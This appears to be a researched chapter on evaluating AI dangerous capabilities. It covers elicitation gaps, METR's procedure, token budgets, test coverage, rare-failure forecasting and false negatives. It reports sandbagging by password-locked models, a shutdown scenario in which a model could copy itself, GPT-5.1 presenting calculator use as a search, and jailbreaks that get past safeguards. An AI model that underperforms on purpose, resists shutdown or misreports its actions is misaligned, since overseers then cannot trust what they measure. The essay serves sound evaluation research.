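The proxies are getting better. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) had a model grade written laboratory instructions. This could reduce the need for expensive experts, though they thought the model's accuracy needed more rigorous study. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because the tidy charts and images that scientists select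 for their papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work. These tasks are more realistic, but they don't involve a beginner using the model's advice.

In 2024, METR hoped for cheap tests whose results have a known relationship to those of full evaluations. In biology, such a relationship would let testers convert a quiz score into a change in a beginner's chance of success. Testers have one large laboratory trial from which to estimate this relationship, and developers have since replaced the models it used.

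## Elicitation: how much of a model's ability a test brings out

Testers can choose the right task and still get a misleading score if they fail to draw out the model's best work. Elicitation can involve prompting, better tools or agent software, or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test showed and the ability that more effort would bring out. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, most evaluations of AI risk tend to underestimate the worst case, sometimes with significant consequences.

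Testers can also make the opposite mistake and supply the ability they meant to measure. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of translating single words from French to English. Telling the model to imitate a professional translator is fair, but putting a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not, because the dictionary supplies the translations. Under the paper's definition, a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. Showing that a model lacks an ability is therefore hard, since nobody can try every prompt.

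### Whose effort a test should imitate

How hard testers should try to bring out a model's abilities depends on whom they are worried about. An ordinary user types a request, perhaps rewords it once or twice, and gives up if the model refuses. Someone who has stolen the weights can train the model to stop refusing, connect it to other software and keep trying for months. The developer will probably get more out of the same model a year later, because its staff will have found better methods. Testers imitating the user and testers imitating the thief could therefore correctly report very different abilities for the same model.

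In its March 2024 guidelines, METR aimed to measure what a model could do with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", meaning improvements people make after the main training. It gave several reasons not to test a model exactly as it is. An employee or a thief may modify it, and so may anyone if the developer publishes the weights. Even if the weights stay safe, many users will try clever prompts and tools, and it is hard to put an upper limit on what they will find. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test, which is harder to get away with if testers actively try to improve its performance. METR expected testers to make a moderate effort and add a safety margin for whatever else an attacker might do.

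OpenAI matches its elicitation effort to the attacker it has in mind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework at length. OpenAI tests with the highest settings, the best agent software available and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. It would also fine-tune the model if it were going to release the weights. It still regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

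### The evidence from 2023

When Apollo Research called for a science of evals in January 2024, much of its evidence concerned prompts. It cited a 2023 study that gave several widely used open-source models a few solved examples before each question and found that subtle changes to the prompt's format moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A swing that large can make the same model look incompetent or expert. In another study, promising a model a $300,000 tip for a better solution improved its performance.

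Apollo Research also described how prompting alone changed which model led on MMLU, the 57-subject exam. In late 2023 Google reported that its Gemini Ultra model had beaten OpenAI's GPT-4 with a new prompting technique. GPT-4 still scored higher with an older technique, which takes the most common of a model's 32 answers to each question. Days later Microsoft introduced a third technique, Medprompt, and with it GPT-4 narrowly beat Google's best result.

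Whether one model slightly outscores another on an exam matters little to safety, but testers of dangerous capabilities need to know the most a model can do. Apollo Research concluded that testers could not tell whether a negative result was meaningful or would be overturned by the next elicitation technique.

### METR's procedure

METR's guidelines are meant to make such negative results more trustworthy. Under them, testers practise on a development set of tasks and take the score from a separate test set.

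1. The testers train the model at least enough to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal. They give it the best agent software they have, which must at a minimum let it reason in writing, run commands on a computer and manage tasks too long for its context window. If they have several versions of the model or the software, they use the one that performs best.
2. They run the agent on the development set and sort its failures. A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task, such as a refusal or a bug that cut off the instructions. A real failure has no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept. A trade-off has an easy fix that might cause trouble on other tasks, as when an agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of budget.
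3. They fix the spurious failures and try in good faith to fix the others. They stop once they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important types if new ones keep emerging.
4. They run the test set. If a spurious failure appears even here, they repair the fault and run the task again, patch the run and let it continue, or count it as a success. Real failures stand.
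5. They look for warning signs in the results and check the whole procedure on a reference model such as GPT-4.
6. They explain in a report why the agent fell short in each run. They also declare that they know of no easy way to improve its performance dramatically, and that their safety margin is large enough.

Most warning signs are odd patterns in the scores. Success should fall steadily as tasks get harder, so failure on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation, and success on very hard ones suggests lucky guesses. Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on the same ten-point task would also need explaining. If the total score drops noticeably after testers discard or repeat runs, METR treats this as evidence that the testers are gaming the evaluation.

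Repairing failures on the test set seems to break ordinary testing practice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators not to look at the final questions while they are still adjusting prompts. It calls tuning on the final data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, because testers can fit their prompts to the questions and overstate the model's ability. As a starting point, it suggests setting aside two to five items for exploration, then using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. METR was more worried about understating a model's ability, and let testers freely repair test-set failures mainly when the fault had a general remedy.

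Testers still have to decide which failures are spurious, and a developer that wants a low score could classify too many as real. METR therefore suggested that a third party read the transcripts and check that the failures counted as real were not spurious.

The signed declaration only required testers to affirm that no known approach would predictably bring large gains within a week. METR accepted that another team might try 100 strategies and find one that did. Ideally, a separate team would later try to beat the testers' score, and someone would compare the projected ability with what agents actually did. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way, and described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

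### One failed run

In a 2023 search for the number of valid votes in an Austrian election, one agent missed the results table and decided to wait until the results came out.

If an agent waits for the results of an election that has already happened, its failure is spurious. METR lists the current date among the facts an agent may lack, and a line in the prompt would supply it for every task. The testers would add the line and rerun the task, even if the task belonged to the test set.

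Suppose the agent now knows the election is over but still misses the table. This failure probably reflects a trade-off, since showing a web page in pieces can hide something important, but showing whole pages can fill up the context window on other tasks. The testers could patch this run anyway, or they could improve the browsing tool on the development tasks and accept any failures that remained on the test set.

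If the agent then found the table but reported all the votes cast instead of only the valid ones, the testers would have no obvious general fix. They would probably count this as a real failure and leave the score unchanged. The first two faults concern the date and the browser, so a tester who stopped at either would not learn whether the model can read an election table.

### What METR's own work added

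METR also measured how much elicitation could add, using 195 tasks that included fixing servers, writing simple web services, answering difficult science questions and making rough numerical estimates. An agent could use up to 500,000 tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) on each task, and its score had levelled off by that limit.

In a simple agent program, GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks after its initial training and on 30% after further training by OpenAI (the June 2023 version). METR then improved the agent by adjusting the prompts and adding tools for browsing, editing files and reading images. It also had the agent draft eight possible actions at each step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best one. The success rate rose to 38%, but the increase from 30% was not statistically significant.

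OpenAI's further training improved its model about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. Testers who work on a raw model, before this further training, can therefore miss most of what it will soon be able to do. This problem affects the tests that Shevlane and colleagues wanted during a training run, when the developer has only a raw model unless it stops to tune a copy.

METR took the smaller second gain as tentative evidence that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once the developer has trained the model competently. But it is easy to make an agent worse. Two publicly available agent programs, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent with the same model.

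METR gave reasons its estimates might be wrong in either direction. It kept some groups of tasks only if an agent built on a later GPT-4 could solve at least one of them, which may exaggerate differences between agents of about that ability. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 5% was probably too low and the jump to 30% too large. But METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, and it did not try some obvious methods, such as training the agent on human demonstrations.

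The choice of tasks also limits the result. Question answering and reasoning made up about 61% of the weighted total, and few tasks resembled a dangerous activity. OpenAI had probably already worked to improve GPT-4 at ordinary questions. It had less reason to improve the abilities an attacker would want, so there may be more room for easy gains in those abilities.

### Compute-equivalent gain

An eight-point gain on METR's tasks is hard to compare with an eight-point gain on a mathematics exam. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common measure, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Suppose a developer trains a model with computing power C, and an enhancement such as a web browser then raises its score. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, where C′ is the computing power needed to train a model to the higher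 score without the enhancement.

In one example, researchers tested a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, on mathematical word problems. They had trained a second copy of the model to judge whether an answer was likely to be right. The first copy wrote 100 answers to each problem, the second rated them, and the researchers submitted the one with the highest rating. The pair outscored a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and no judge. Training the larger model had taken about 26 times as much computing power, so adding the judge helped more than a 26-fold increase in training computing power. Training the judge took only about 0.05% as much computing power as the original training, although producing each submitted answer took some 200 times as much as it would have without the judge.

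Davidson and colleagues found that most of the enhancements they surveyed had a gain above 5 and some had one above 20, while fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Gains of that size could use up the 1.5-fold safety margin in Anthropic's 2023 policy and make a model dangerous without further large-scale training. Davidson and colleagues advised developers to test with the best enhancements available, treat the result as a lower bound and add safeguards early. They noted that Anthropic already counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts.

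Davidson and colleagues acknowledge problems with the unit. The gain depends on the task. Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, gained more than 20 on factual knowledge but nothing significant on translation, even though it had a translation tool. A very high gain may also mean only that extra computing power hardly helps on that benchmark. One enhanced model had an estimated gain of 1.2 million on hard mathematics problems. Combined enhancements probably add less than their separate gains suggest, but Davidson and colleagues had too little data to work out how much less.

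For tests of autonomous agents, the calculation is often impossible. A bare language model cannot browse the web or run code, however much computing power went into training it, so no value of C′ exists. Davidson and colleagues thought comparing two kinds of agent software was more promising, but little data was available.

### Models with a hidden ability

METR could not say how close its 38% came to GPT-4's limit, because nobody knew it. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by building models whose hidden ability they knew in advance. They trained a capable model to do good work when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the good work without the password. Their tasks included writing code, solving mathematics problems, answering MMLU questions and explaining faults in code.

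On tasks with long answers, further training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer carries little information. Training on demonstrations from one subject usually recovered performance in the others, even when each subject had its own password.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered much more than their number. When they came from a weaker model, the recovered performance was often far below the true level, however many there were. Anthropic had used this kind of method to look for dangerous abilities in Claude 3, fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues wrote that their finding weakened the conclusions that could be drawn from such tests.

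They also tried reinforcement learning, which requires a way to tell good answers from bad but no demonstrations. It recovered most of the ability when the locked model sometimes answered correctly by itself. It worked less well on mathematics, because the locked model imitated a weaker model that was so bad at mathematics that there were rarely correct answers to reward. Elicitation may therefore be hardest for abilities beyond those of any available human expert, because nobody can write good demonstrations of them.

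A model that held back on purpose might be harder to unlock than one locked with a simple password. In a smaller experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. The method also tests only whether training can reveal abilities that some prompt could already bring out, not how much new ability better tools would add. METR suggested running its whole procedure on a password-locked model to see whether the score changed, but did not require it.

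### Better access and better agent software

Testers need more than a chat window to use these training methods. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) reported in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get little time and limited access to a model and information about it. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. The paper proposes three levels of access, from sending prompts with minimal information about the model to working with its internals and having comprehensive information. Model versions that don't refuse requests, which OpenAI and the American government's testing centre now use, remove one large source of spurious failure, but they don't let an outside evaluator retrain a model.

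Agent software has also improved, and it may no longer account for most of the gap. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compared METR's agent software with the programming products that Anthropic and OpenAI sell for use with their models. Neither product did better than METR's default software, at least for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. One of METR's programs simply has the agent act, see the result and act again. The comparison covers only two models and METR's own tasks, but it is some evidence that testers with modest resources can keep up with the companies on agent software.

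Some researchers go further and think the elicitation gap has stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4. Developers now use large amounts of reinforcement learning to make their models good at agent tasks, which replaces much of what testers had to do by hand in 2024. Others reply that developers have worked far harder on coding than on, say, operating a graphical web browser, and that people have kept finding abilities in models long after release. The first group usually leaves out runs that use vast amounts of computing power, which it considers too inefficient to matter.

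### What token limits hid in 2026

Those long runs turned out to be affordable. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by UK AISI in March 2026, describes tests in which the institute and the security company Irregular gave agents far larger token budgets than usual for private hacking tasks. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, 100 times METR's limit in 2024. Agents solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

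Older models usually levelled off early because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. Models from November 2025 onwards made productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Their success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. UK AISI gave the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, which could put it over a safety threshold. The institute cautioned that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely, and that METR's results suggested the pattern might not hold for all software tasks.

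UK AISI tested larger attacks in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. Seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance again kept rising with the logarithm of computing power, and the researchers saw no plateau.

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from later in 2026, gives the clearest estimate of how much ability a test misses when its token limit is low. It uses the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. On the institute's narrower hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more than older ones,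 so testing at the lower budget also underestimated the pace of progress. Over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher budget.

A fixed token limit distorts results predictably, because longer tasks need more tokens. UK AISI compared 78 of its hacking tasks with 211 of METR's software tasks and found that the fewest tokens used in a successful run grew roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's work. A limit that is generous for short tasks therefore cuts off the long ones, which matter most to anyone worried about autonomous attacks.

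More computing power improves results on some tasks but not others. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on software engineering tasks. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model levelled off within its usual budget. UK AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it wrote. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that when results stay flat, the extra computing power may be useless for the task, or the rules of the test may have kept the agent from using it.

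### Why effort still has no agreed unit

Each of these methods measures effort differently, and none of the measures converts into another.

| Measure | Where it comes from | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the original training cost, up to 1% | Anthropic's 2023 policy | How well the testers spent it |
| Compute-equivalent gain | Davidson and colleagues | Tasks that a bare model cannot attempt |
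| Types of failure addressed, at least the top five | METR | How hard the testers tried to fix each one |
| Level of access | Charnock and colleagues | What evaluators did with the access |
| Tokens per attempt | UK AISI | Earlier work on prompts, tools and training |

The password experiments show why computing power, Apollo Research's proposed measure of effort, is not enough. A single good demonstration recovered more of a hidden ability than any number of poor ones, so measuring the amount of effort is of little use unless testers can also judge its quality. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and notes that methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. A week's work on one model may therefore achieve far more or less than a week's work on another.

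Without a unit, testers can still describe what they did. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), if a claim about a model's abilities leaves out how the testers elicited them, it is only a claim about a testing configuration. UK AISI now tests models at several budgets and reports the whole curve. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether the hardest task a model can solve has stopped getting harder as the budget grows. This would give testers a stopping rule for computing power, but not for prompts, tools or training. For those, the International Network asks evaluators in its 2026 guidance to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why, but does not specify how many to try.

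## Coverage: how much of the possible danger a test suite samples

Testers can bring out everything a model can do on the tasks they set and still know nothing about the tasks they left out. Coverage is the share of relevant tasks, situations and threats that a set of tests samples. It can fall short at three levels, as a suite on chemical weapons illustrates:

- Wordings of one question. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may answer if the user claims to be a toxicologist, writes in another language or simply asks again.
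- Tasks within a threat. An attacker also has to buy ingredients without attracting attention, and to store and release the product. Questions about synthesis alone don't test whether the model helps with these steps.
- Threats that nobody has thought of. Nobody writes a question about an attack that nobody has imagined.

Testers can cover more wordings by running more trials, which mainly takes computing power. To cover more tasks, they need experts who know how attacks work. To cover unforeseen threats, they need some way of noticing dangers they weren't looking for.

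### The evals gap

In *The Evals Gap* (November 2024), Apollo Research warned that the number and quality of tests needed for rigorous safety claims could outpace those available. It described existing tests as spot checks because they covered only a few scenarios in each area of risk. Some necessary tests did not exist. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic was still deciding which abilities would require ASL-4 safeguards, so nobody could yet have built a full set of tests for them.

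Apollo Research described low coverage as a consensus among the developers, outside testers, academics and government staff it had met. It noted in a footnote that this was its own reading of those conversations and that it had not conducted structured interviews. Apollo Research also builds evaluations, and it asked for more funding for such work in the post. But the published studies support the claim that coverage is low. METR's 2023 study had 12 tasks, and RAND's trial of biological attack planning had four scenarios.

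According to the post, building a good test suite can take a small research team several months of full-time work, and running the tests is often only about 10% of the total effort and cost. A funder who pays only for running tests therefore leaves most of the work unfunded.

Apollo Research expected the gap to widen as models improved. GPT-4 has many more uses than GPT-2, so testers have more to check. Each test also becomes harder to build. Until shortly before the post, testers could assess most relevant behaviour with sets of questions, but testing an agent requires complex tasks. Apollo compared the problem to jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Developers search for these before release, but a few testers with limited time can't try everything that users will, and users had jailbroken almost every recent model within hours or days.

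### What a run of clean trials can guarantee

Apollo Research's example of a statistical guarantee was a bad outcome in fewer than 1 in 10,000 normal uses. A short calculation gives the number of trials this would take. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence can reject any value of p for which this chance is below 5%. The highest rate they cannot reject satisfies

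(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no failures, and 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 trials.

Few tests of agents come near these numbers. Twenty runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%. The UK institute paid about $10 for an average long hacking attempt, so 30,000 attempts at one kind of task on one model would cost about $300,000. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, call the number of runs needed for tight bounds on very rare failures prohibitive.

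A rate of 1 in 10,000 is also not especially low for a popular product, since it allows 100,000 failures in a billion messages. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that wrongly complies with one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts from users would contain about a hundred. An attacker can also keep trying. If a model gives useful help once in 10,000 attempts, someone who tries 30,000 times has a 95% chance of getting it at least once, though he still has to recognise the good answer.

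The guarantee holds only for the kind of input that testers sampled. Thirty thousand runs of one prompt can bound the failure rate for that prompt, but not for other wordings. A guarantee about attackers would require a random sample of their requests, and attackers change their requests when one fails. For tasks within a threat, there is usually no population to sample from. METR chose its 12 tasks by judgement, so even if a model failed all of them, the result would not give a 95% bound on its success rate at autonomous replication in general.

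### Forecasting the worst case from a small sample

If a test contains no failures, it can still show how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to predict the worst result among many queries from a much smaller number. Most of them worked at Anthropic. Their method has four steps:

1. Testers estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single reply to it shows the dangerous behaviour. A query that the model nearly always refuses may still have a small chance of working.
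2. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods, suggests that the highest scores will follow a simple pattern on this scale.
3. They take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. They then fit a straight line.
4. They extend the line to rarer queries. The score that one query in 100,000 should reach is the forecast for the most dangerous of 100,000 queries.

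Suppose that, out of 1,000 queries, the tenth most effective works once in 1,000 attempts and the most effective works once in 100. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −6.9 and −4.6, so the logarithm for the best query is a third closer to zero. If every tenfold increase in the number of queries brings the logarithm for the best query a third closer to zero, the best of 10,000 queries will work about 5% of the time and the best of 100,000 about 13%.

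Jones and colleagues tested whether a small sample of queries can forecast the worst result in a much larger one, using requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. To keep costs down, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. The average error was about fiftyfold, so some errors must have been much larger than tenfold.

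The forecasts never extended more than a thousandfold beyond the sample, whereas the most popular models answer billions of queries a day. The small and large samples also came from the same source, so the experiment could not show what happens when users ask for something the testers did not think of.

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts labeled "toxic" and measured the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one of the worse cases, it was about 60 times too low, even though it extrapolated from 250 prompts to only 2,050. One cause they identify in theory is a kind of dangerous prompt that is common enough to turn up in use but too rare to appear in the test. No forecaster can predict the model's response to such prompts if its response to ordinary ones carries little information about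 them. They suggest training the model to fail more predictably, which reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. An outside tester could not do this, because only the developer can train the model.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model will fail on a single request. Testers sample replies from a less safe version of the model, which fails often, and weight each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than running the original model repeatedly, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000.

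Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, mixed a small open model with a less safe version in varying proportions and extrapolated the trend in failure rate back to the original. This took up to 30 times fewer runs, but they have no theory for why the trend should be straight. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use the model's internal signals, without a second model, to spend more of the budget on half-written replies that seem to be heading towards a failure.

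These methods make it easier to cover one request thoroughly. They all depend on a model's internals or on the probabilities it assigns to each word, which outside testers often cannot see, and none of them helps testers choose which requests to test.

### Tests that models write and run

Models can help choose which situations to test. By 2023, Anthropic had used its models to write multiple-choice tests, and newer tools have a model run the whole test. In Petri, which Fronsdal and colleagues released in 2025, a researcher describes a suspected fault. An auditor model invents a situation, plays the user and the software tools, and talks with the model under test over many turns. This lets testers try far more situations than they could write by hand.

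*ANCHOR* (2026) reports that existing auditors, when asked to act as malicious users, either refuse or fail to obtain harmful results, which makes models look safer than they are. It proposes auditors that play attackers in scenarios based on real cases.

A large number of runs can also cover less than it seems to. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an audit that tested four behaviours, including resistance to being shut down, with 16 scenarios and twenty runs of each model. In one scenario, the model had an opportunity to copy itself before a shutdown. Several comparison models scored 0, meaning no misbehaviour, but some never noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work. Those runs give no evidence about what the models would do if they did notice.

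### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has a way to test models in situations that nobody chose, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations that users had held with an earlier ChatGPT model, removed identifying information, deleted the last reply and had the unreleased model write a new one. Another model then searched the new replies for 20 known kinds of misbehaviour and for kinds not seen before. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

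OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 13 cases in which the frequency of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. The replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7. The replay's typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. But for GPT-5.4, the replay did no better overall on the preregistered measure than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

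The replay also offers the best evidence that testers can catch a fault nobody had thought of. GPT-5.1 repeatedly used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues showed in retrospect that an automated search of the replayed conversations would have found this "calculator hacking" before release. This evidence covers only one, fairly common fault, and the forecast for the same fault in GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. The researchers trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the real product, which they expect they can fix.

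Replaying old conversations reveals little about the catastrophic misuse that dangerous-capability evaluations are meant to detect. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Old conversations also contain few requests for abilities that no earlier model had, since users would have had no reason to make them. OpenAI therefore still relies on red teaming and targeted tests for rare, severe risks. Outsiders don't have the company's conversations, but they can use public ones. Williams and colleagues found that a public collection called WildChat gave useful though less accurate forecasts, which were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

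### Whether money, people and time can close the gap

Apollo Research claimed in 2024 that every problem it had described was "solvable with more resources, people, and time". It asked for funding for outside test builders, government institutes and companies' own evaluation teams, and for market incentives that reward this work.

When the post appeared on an online forum, one reader asked why anyone should believe that effective tests were possible even in principle, and suspected Apollo Research of wishful thinking. Another argued that no test suite could prove that a model would remain incapable of something whatever methods people later invented. This reader thought such proof would require a complete science of AI, and that better suites would only give experts a firmer basis for their judgement. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* makes a related argument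 about searching for inputs that cause a catastrophe. There are so many possible inputs that a thorough search may be impossible, so the centre wants methods that estimate the risk of catastrophe without finding such an input.

Apollo Research conceded that strict guarantees were out of reach. It defended the weaker aim of forecasting a range for a model's abilities and adding safeguards if the upper end crossed a threshold. It expected testers to learn how much extra effort improves a model's performance, and to correct their forecasts by checking how wrong earlier ones had been. On this view, a test suite should be judged by whether its forecasts come true rather than whether it covers everything. OpenAI's replays are the kind of check Apollo called for, though they forecast behaviour rather than dangerous ability.

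Outside testers have had little time to do any of this. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the testing periods that developers and evaluators have made public. Its compiler used an AI model for the research and checked parts of it by hand.

| Model and release | Outside tester | Testing period |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
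| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The list leaves out the many tests whose length nobody disclosed, so it may not be typical. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk, and none of the listed tests lasted that long. Building a suite takes months, so testers who get a week can run only tests they already have. Apollo Research had access to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release but gave no formal assessment, because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

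Money buys less testing than it did in 2024. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers had days instead of the weeks they used to get. Several testers often share one connection to the model with a cap on its use, so they can't run the tens of thousands of trials that a tight bound requires. Harder tests also cost more to build. A company asked the testing firm EquiStamp for a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, which would need unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp's chief executive said he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

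Apollo Research's list of remedies also leaves out access, which developers control. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that evaluators have to maintain good relations with the companies because access is voluntary. Governments can also interfere with access. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that the White House had asked American developers not to share new models with the UK institute before release, and dropped the request only in October 2026.

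Since early 2026, some developers have let outsiders examine more than the finished model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a month-long assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers would be able to use Anthropic's internal systems much as its employees do.

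This kind of access lets evaluators examine situations that no test of a finished model covers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that the break-in at Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (November 2026) that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, studying training, testing and internal use and looking for attempts by models to undermine the company's control over them.

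More time has not brought full coverage in OpenAI's AI safety pilot either. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December, Apollo Research considered the access OpenAI gave it too narrow for a credible assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

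## False negatives: what a clean result can show

A false negative is a test result that misses a dangerous ability the model has. The wrong task, weak elicitation or a gap in coverage can each produce one. Testers can't tell from a model's failure alone which of these happened, if any, so they have to judge how much the failure should reassure them.

If a model breaks into a test server once without cheating, it can break into that kind of server, and later failures don't change this. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or may have had the wrong tools, a bad prompt or bad luck. In a 2024 test using the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug. With better agent software from Google's Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them in one attempt and all of them when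 it could try several times. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite this case to argue that tests can establish a minimum for a model's abilities but not a maximum.

### The arithmetic of a clean result

How much a clean result should reassure us depends on how likely testers thought it was, before the test, that the model had the ability. It also depends on the detection rate, which is the chance that the test reveals the ability in a model that has it.

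Suppose testers examine 1,000 models, of which 200 have a dangerous ability. Their test has a detection rate of 70% and never raises a false alarm, so it catches 140 of the 200 and misses 60. The 800 harmless models also test clean, so 60 of the 860 clean results, or about 7%, are false negatives. With a detection rate of 30%, the test misses 140 models, and about 15% of the 940 clean results are false negatives. Likewise, if a single model has a 20% chance of having the ability, a clean result lowers that chance to about 7% on the better test and about 15% on the worse one.

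| Detection rate | Chance left after a clean result, starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 41% |
| 70% | 7% | 23% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 9% |
| 96% | 1% | 4% |

A second test helps only if it can catch a capability that the first one missed. If a model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous capability, one clean result from a test that catches 70% of cases lowers that chance to about 7%. A clean result from a second, equally sensitive test lowers it to about 2% if the two tests miss cases for unrelated reasons. But if both tests rely on the same faulty web browser, the second may add nothing, and the chance stays at 7%.

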